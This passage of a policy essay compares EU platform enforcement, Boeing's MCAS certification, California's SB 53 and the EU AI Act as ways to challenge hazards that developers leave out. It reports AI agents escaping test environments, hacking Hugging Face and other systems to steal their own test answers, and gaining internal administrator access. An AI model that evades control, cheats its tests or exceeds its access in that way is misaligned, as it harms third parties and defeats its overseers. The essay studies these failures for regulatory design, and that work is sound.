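However, the case was slow. Temu's first assessment was due around the end of September 2024. The preliminary finding came about 10 months after that date, and the fine about 20 months after it. Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision "does not reflect the current state of our systems". In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the problems, which includes a risk analysis specific to its platform. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce a new interim assessment, which puts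 it nearly two and a half years after the 2024 one was due.

The Commission has preliminarily found that Temu classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but didn't prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Similarly, the Nimrod's fatal hazard was on a list, but nobody dealt with it.

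### TikTok and the evidence it already had

The European Commission's case against TikTok concerns a hazard that the company named but, in the Commission's view, failed to examine. The first finding, in February 2026, covered addictive features such as videos that play endlessly one after another. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok would have needed little or no new research to find these figures, because an app company can count how often people open its app.

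The November finding concerned "rabbit holes", in which someone who lingers on a few sad videos gets more and more of them. Each video may be harmless and within TikTok's rules, but the damage comes from repetition. TikTok's 2025 assessment described this as "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined how the company rated the risk.

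TikTok rated rabbit holes as part of a category that also included overuse of the app and users comparing themselves with others. It rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as "likely", which made the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell from these ratings how dangerous TikTok thought rabbit holes were, or whether it thought them worse for a child of 13 than for an adult.

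TikTok also supported the lower rating with evidence that didn't measure its main safeguard. That safeguard spreads out similar videos that don't break the rules, but TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking them. As Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. An AI developer could make the same error by citing the number of accounts it had banned as evidence that its model wouldn't escape control.

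TikTok seems to have had a much better source of data. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, according to which TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. If Bloomberg's account is right, TikTok could compare this group with its other users to measure the effect of the changes, and it probably had the data to support or refute the rating.

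The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Its officials told reporters they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They had spent two and a half years building their testing tools, and kept the methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which Amnesty International had documented the same rabbit holes. The first came out in November 2023, three years before the Commission's finding.

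These are still accusations. The February finding came almost two years after the investigation opened, and TikTok promised to fight it "through every means available" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The Commission had not published the full findings when Verfassungsblog (2026) analysed them that March, so outside experts could judge the case only from the Commission's own summary.

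The investigation has already influenced legislation, though. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals, such as how long a child watches, when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok case had directly inspired this provision, so a broad duty to assess risks had helped legislators decide what a specific rule should cover.

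The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including ones in which AI-generated public figures appear to recommend investments. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. The Commission says Meta never properly analysed the risk or learned from experience.

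### X and the chatbot outside the assessment

The dispute with X concerns what a company has to assess. X has deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

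Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X acknowledged that child abuse material was a difficult area but called its spread a "low risk item". On child protection, the reports dealt mostly with users' ages and minors' access to the platform, a focus that does little to protect children whose photographs other people upload.

Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in X's assessment. That is one scholar's reading, and the Commission hasn't ruled on it. X might argue that Grok is a separate product. If a company can exclude a product from its assessment this way, it can omit all of that product's hazards at once. An AI developer could do the same by assessing a model but not the agents it builds around that model.

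The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026, soon after the images spread. It will decide whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This includes whether X wrote a special risk assessment before launching those features and sent it to the Commission, EUbusiness reports. Ofcom's investigation, opened two weeks earlier, also covers whether X reassessed its risks before making significant changes.

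If X never wrote the assessment, that should be one of the easier failures to prove, because the law sets a deadline for it. The Commission must still show that Grok's features were likely to have a critical impact on X's risks. X could reply that a text chatbot in 2024 didn't meet that test and that each later feature was a small addition. AI developers also improve their models in small steps, and a duty that applies only to critical changes gives them a reason to describe every change as minor.

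More than ten months later, the Commission has made no preliminary finding about Grok. In its 2026 report, X accepted that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly treated the problem as one of images made elsewhere.

Without waiting for the result, the EU banned AI tools that "nudify" people, and the ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the one it had. There is good reason to want both. To enforce the ban, a regulator only has to show that a tool does the forbidden thing, whereas under the DSA it has to argue about what a diligent company would have assessed. But the EU adopted the ban after the images had appeared, and only the duty to assess could have made X consider the hazard beforehand.

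### What carries over to frontier AI

In the cases against TikTok and Meta, the company had identified the hazard in writing, and the Commission objected to how it had analysed or reduced it. Temu's assessment also covered illegal products. So the DSA's broad categories did make these companies name the main risks, and the weakness was usually in how well they analysed them. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice may well do the same, covering its four named risks but analysing them poorly.

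The cases can't show how many hazards platforms missed altogether, because a hazard that nobody has noticed doesn't lead to an investigation. Journalists, charities or consumer groups had publicised most of these problems before the Commission acted. Nobody has calculated a figure for platforms like the one for British builders.

Outside scholars could scrutinize the platforms' risk assessments because the platforms had to publish them. Vergnolle established that X's reports left out Grok, and Isola criticized TikTok's ratings in detail. Under the EU's code for AI models, the full reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so outside scholars couldn't do this work. Developers have good reasons to keep some results secret, particularly on weapons, but publishing a list of the risks they considered and their rating for each would rarely help someone plan an attack.

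Outside testing works less well for AI. A tester needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in a share p of trials. If three chargers in ten are dangerous, ten purchases are enough. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 conversations. A regulator could automate these conversations, but it would still have to know what to look for. It also couldn't count catastrophes as the Commission counted bad chargers, because none may have happened yet. In a dispute over whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, both sides would have to rely on indirect tests.

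Delay would also do more harm with AI. When the Commission takes 20 months over Temu, some customers buy dangerous chargers, but a better assessment still protects later customers. After 20 months, an AI developer has probably replaced its model several times and could object, with more justification than Temu, that the findings are out of date. If the omitted hazard has already caused a catastrophe, a better assessment comes too late. Future cases may go faster now that the Commission has built its testing tools and won its first argument about what "diligently" requires, but they would have to go much faster to keep up with new models.

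The biggest difference between platforms and AI developers is that platforms operate in public. Anyone can buy a toy from Temu or watch what TikTok recommends, so consumer groups and Amnesty could gather evidence without asking permission. Outsiders can examine a released model in some of the same ways, but not a model that a company uses only for its own research. The DSA's duty to assess risks wouldn't cover that internal model even if the company's chatbot were on the Commission's list, because the duty applies to the service people use in the EU. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal OpenAI test at the time, so outside testers posing as customers could not have come across them.

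## How can a regulator challenge a hazard that a developer left out?

Hugging Face detected and shut down an intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reports. A regulator that wants to act before anyone gets hurt has to find hazards missing from a developer's risk assessment itself, instead of waiting for a victim to report them. It then has to win the argument that the developer should have included them.

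### What a challenge needs

Suppose the developer of the medicine model publishes an assessment that doesn't mention hoarding, and a hospital pharmacist writes to the regulator about it. The letter helps, but the regulator also needs information from the developer, such as its test plans and the number of wholesalers that use the model. Without this information, the regulator can't tell whether the developer overlooked the hazard, rejected it for a good reason or hid it.

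The regulator also needs expertise. Someone on its staff has to be able to build a simulated market, run thirty copies of the model in it, and answer the developer's engineers when they object that the simulation is unrealistic. It also needs a standard for judging the omission. If the law only requires the developer to describe honestly whatever search it chose to make, the regulator has no case even if it can prove that hoarding is a serious danger.

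The regulator then needs a power that suits the problem. An order to cap each agent's purchases might help patients this winter, whereas a fine paid two years later would come too late for them.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is limited, as it usually is for a new hazard. Suppose half the experts think the agents would hoard and half think they wouldn't. The developer can keep selling the model if the regulator has to prove the danger, but has to pause sales if it must first show that the model is safe. Britain's offshore regulator can refuse a safety case because of doubts alone, but few regulators outside such industries can do that.

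### How Boeing's hazard rating escaped challenge

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had most of these things when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. It had engineers, detailed standards and the power to keep the aircraft on the ground, and Boeing had to satisfy it before selling any. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

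In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. It had also identified the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't, and its engineers had rated the result in normal flight as "major".

That rating determined how much work followed. American aviation rules allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight-hours, but a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion, a 10,000-fold difference. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure with all the cockpit warnings it would set off. The pilots in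 both crashes had to deal with those warnings and the software at the same time.

Boeing then changed the design. The original MCAS worked only at high speed, when two kinds of sensor both indicated an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a single sensor could trigger it, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

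The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. A House of Representatives committee found the same year that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

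The FAA had little chance of contesting the rating because the people with the expertise didn't have the information. It had also authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf, which left fewer people outside the company to question it.

After the first crash, however, the FAA had evidence of the danger and still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The House committee disclosed an FAA analysis from December 2018, which estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators. A regulator with the evidence and the power to act can still hesitate when acting would be very expensive for a large company.

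An AI developer could repeat the MCAS sequence without being dishonest. It might assess a model as a chatbot, rate the risk of bad purchasing advice as minor because a person reads the advice first, and six months later let the model place orders itself. The old rating would then no longer fit the product. A law can guard against this by requiring the developer to reassess every rating that depends on a feature it has changed, and to send the regulator a list of those changes. Boeing's engineers had that information and could have written it down in a page or two.

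### What California and Brussels can do

The table compares the means that SB 53 gives California with those that the AI Office has been able to use since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Published frameworks and reports, confidential summaries of risks from in-house use, and reports of some incidents | Model reports, plus any further documents and information the office needs to judge compliance |
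| Expertise | State emergency officials and the Attorney General's lawyers, with no power to test a model | The office's own staff, outside experts whom it can appoint, and a scientific panel that can send it formal alerts |
| Standard | The developer's own framework, and a ban on misleading statements | The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Power | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Orders to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines |
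| Burden of proof | The Attorney General must prove a violation | The Commission must prove a breach, but a provider outside the code must show that its own method is adequate |

California most obviously lacks the AI Office's power to evaluate a model. If the office still has doubts after reading a provider's documents, or the scientific panel warns of a risk, the office can demand access to the model through its API, or to its source code, and run its own tests. In the hoarding case, it could appoint someone to test the model in a simulated antibiotic market. If the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the provider to reduce that risk, without waiting for a shortage or proving that one was about to happen.

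The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A provider can also be fined for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Without these additional fines, a developer hiding a hazard would do better to refuse questions than answer them.

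These powers have limits. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so the office's authority over a model still being tested in a San Francisco laboratory is much less certain. The office must also give reasons for its requests, and providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission's cases against online platforms, under a law with similar powers, took years. The office also needs some reason to suspect a particular hazard before it can know which test to run.

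California's SB 53 doesn't reserve a right for officials to ask developers follow-up questions. It requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the word "whether" gives developers a lot of discretion. The Attorney General can subpoena a developer in an investigation, as he can any business, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to give the state's experts access to its model. The public will learn even less, because the state's emergency office must leave out of its annual summary of incidents anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

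### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

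There is a decent argument for involving a court. An order to withdraw a model could cost its developer billions of dollars and disrupt the businesses that rely on it, and an official might issue one for political reasons or in a panic. Judges regularly weigh emergency requests and can decide them within days.

But the test works poorly for a hazard that the developer never examined. To show that a catastrophe is imminent, the government would need test results or records of near misses. It won't have test results if the developer never ran the tests or kept the results to itself. So a developer that investigates less is less likely to face an order. Even on the morning of the shortage, the government couldn't show that the hoarding model posed an imminent catastrophe, because nobody would yet have evidence that the agents were going to act together.

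Congress could keep the court's role and change what the government has to show. If the government showed reasonable grounds to suspect a serious hazard, a judge might order the developer to run a specific test or let an evaluator run it. Blocking the model could still require strong proof. It makes sense to require less evidence for a test, because testing a model burdens the developer far less than withdrawing it.

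### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, rated "High" for cybersecurity, in early February. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to detect whether the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

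OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability.

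It is reasonable to save the most demanding safeguards, as OpenAI's reading does, for models that can work alone for days, because they have many more chances to sabotage something than models that stop after an hour. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought they weren't ambiguous at all.

OpenAI's timing is harder to defend, because it explained what its rule meant in the same documents that announced a model the rule might apply to. SB 53's rule on changes to a framework does little to prevent this, since a company can describe almost any change as a clarification. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

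Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. To win in court, the Attorney General would have had to establish what the sentence meant and what the model could do. OpenAI had written the sentence and was the main source of evidence about the model's abilities.

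When asked about the case, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. But one could also conclude that it is quite difficult to catch a company breaking a rule when the company wrote the rule and then explains what it meant.

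In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If California applied the same principle to safety frameworks, developers would have a strong reason to write clearly. They might also write less, so the rule would work best alongside minimum requirements that developers couldn't leave out.

### Did the Hugging Face attack cross the "Critical" line?

The autonomy argument could not be used for long. The two models behind the July 2026 Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, spent about two and a half days trying to steal the answers to their own test. Johnston asked where the missing safeguards were now that a model had clearly shown long-range autonomy.

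Critics also asked about OpenAI's much bigger promise to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, a model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

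Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria, and Johnston said that it would on a plain reading. The agents had found at least one previously unknown flaw, reached the internet through it and attacked another company over a weekend. But Johnston also saw how OpenAI might dispute this conclusion. The first route refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind, which gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI might also dispute whether Hugging Face counted as well defended, or whether the attack was new enough.

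OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. Seventeen days after disclosing the attack, it warned that Astra might be Critical, and Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some internal work on that model until it had stronger security controls. This was a real response, but OpenAI decided when to act and which model to act on, and no official was responsible for ruling on the July models.

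It isn't clear that California could have enforced the promise to halt, either. OpenAI had written its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and by July Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. If a court agreed, a developer could keep its most impressive promises out of the document that the state can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to a promise that the company didn't intend to keep, but proving intent is much harder than proving that a safeguard was missed.

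At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack also fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, saying it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI finds that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident don't cover the attack. The fourth, on models that deceive their developer, might, but it excludes tests designed to elicit deception.

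The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

### Why California sued under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

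The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It describes similar attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health records. It also alleges that, in another incident, groups of agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

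Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most a third of them. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

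OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, which supports his point about the rest of the industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

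In the first big case about a frontier model that escaped control, the Attorney General cited two laws on the complaint's title page, both much older and more general than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but it could still be part of the case, because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to pursue a breach of another statute.

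The remedies explain that choice better than the size of the penalties does. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he calls illegal. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so with two defendants the state would need to prove 200 violations by both of them to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. It might manage that if a court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise.

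Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to argue about what OpenAI's framework should have contained. To show deception, it can compare what the company told the public about secure test environments and constant monitoring with what happened. To show nuisance, it can argue that the testing put the public in unreasonable danger, regardless of what OpenAI had promised or whether 50 people were likely to be hurt. SB 53 provides no basis for an argument like the nuisance one, because it sets no minimum standard for a framework's content.

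So a regulator can contest the substance of a developer's safety work in California, but it has to use a law other than the AI safety law, such as public nuisance law. Courts decide what is a public nuisance case by case, so developers can't know in advance what a judge will consider unreasonable. These cases can also take many years. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. And the state brought this case after an attack; it would have been far harder to persuade a judge in June that OpenAI's testing was a nuisance.

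The complaint could also discourage developers from writing about hazards. To show that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", the state points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The argument is fair, but a company that had never written about the hazard would have given the state less to quote. A duty to search for hazards would remove this advantage of staying silent, because the state could then use a developer's silence against it too.

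### Would the proposed reforms help?

OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger protection against models bypassing a company's internal security controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

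The monitoring requirement is the best part of this proposal. Under the current law, a developer that doesn't watch its agents has nothing to report, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But the definition fits the last accident so closely that it would exclude agents that deleted another company's files without reading them, or bought up its supply of antibiotics. The proposal adds one more hazard to the list but still leaves the Attorney General with no standard for judging the developer's search for others.

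Proposals in California in November 2026 for baseline standards and independent oversight address that gap more directly. With a baseline, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been about a sentence that the state had written, and the state or a court could have decided what it meant. But a baseline that specifies safeguards for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be another list of harms. It would help more with omitted hazards if it set minimum requirements for how developers search for hazards: running many copies of an agent together, consulting people who work where customers will use the model, and recording each hazard considered and rejected.

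Independent oversight would supply the expertise, provided that the overseer may question the developer's conclusions. The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have met that condition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, and would have checked only that companies complied "with their own safety protocols".

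Staffing would also be difficult. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Few people do this work, as the study's list of contributors shows. Since contributing, one has joined the state's emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

A White House accord may bring in outside auditors sooner. Under the September 2026 accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month the auditors may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules.

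Auditors could still find things that a regulator would miss. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An auditor with access to the logs could check how often that monitoring fails. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor that finds a hazard the developer left out can't order anyone to assess it. The auditor's findings would give a regulator a case only if the auditor had to report them to the regulator and a law made the omission a violation.

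A more modest reform would have a public body keep a reference list of hazards and require each developer to say, for every entry, how it had assessed the hazard or why it hadn't. Ofcom's register of online harms already works partly in this way. Because developers could still reject entries, the list could be much longer than one in a statute, and officials could add to it quickly.

Suppose the pharmacist's warning gets "many agents buying the same essential goods at once" added to the list. The developer of the medicine model then has three choices. It can test for hoarding. It can write that it didn't test because the model isn't used for purchasing, but a regulator that learns of the 32 wholesalers can then accuse it of making a false statement, which even SB 53 forbids. Or it can write that it knows about the wholesalers and considers the risk small, which puts its reasons on record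 for a pharmacist, a rival or a judge to challenge. At present the developer can leave the subject out, which is much harder to penalise than a false answer.

The workload is manageable. If the list had 300 entries and a developer spent an average of two hours on each, the work would take 600 hours, or about four months for one person, and most answers would carry over to the next model. The greater risk is that a developer would paste the same vague sentence under 250 of the entries. A regulator could discourage that by picking ten answers at random each year and demanding the evidence behind them. Answers about weapons would have to stay confidential, but few of the others would help an attacker.

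This duty would not cover hazards that nobody outside the company had thought of. For those, a regulator depends on the developer's own search, staff who are willing to talk, and incident reports that arrive early enough to be useful. The duty would have covered agents that break out of a test environment, because OpenAI had already described that danger in its own framework. OpenAI would have had to state in writing how it was monitoring the models it was about to test, and an official could have asked to see the monitor working.
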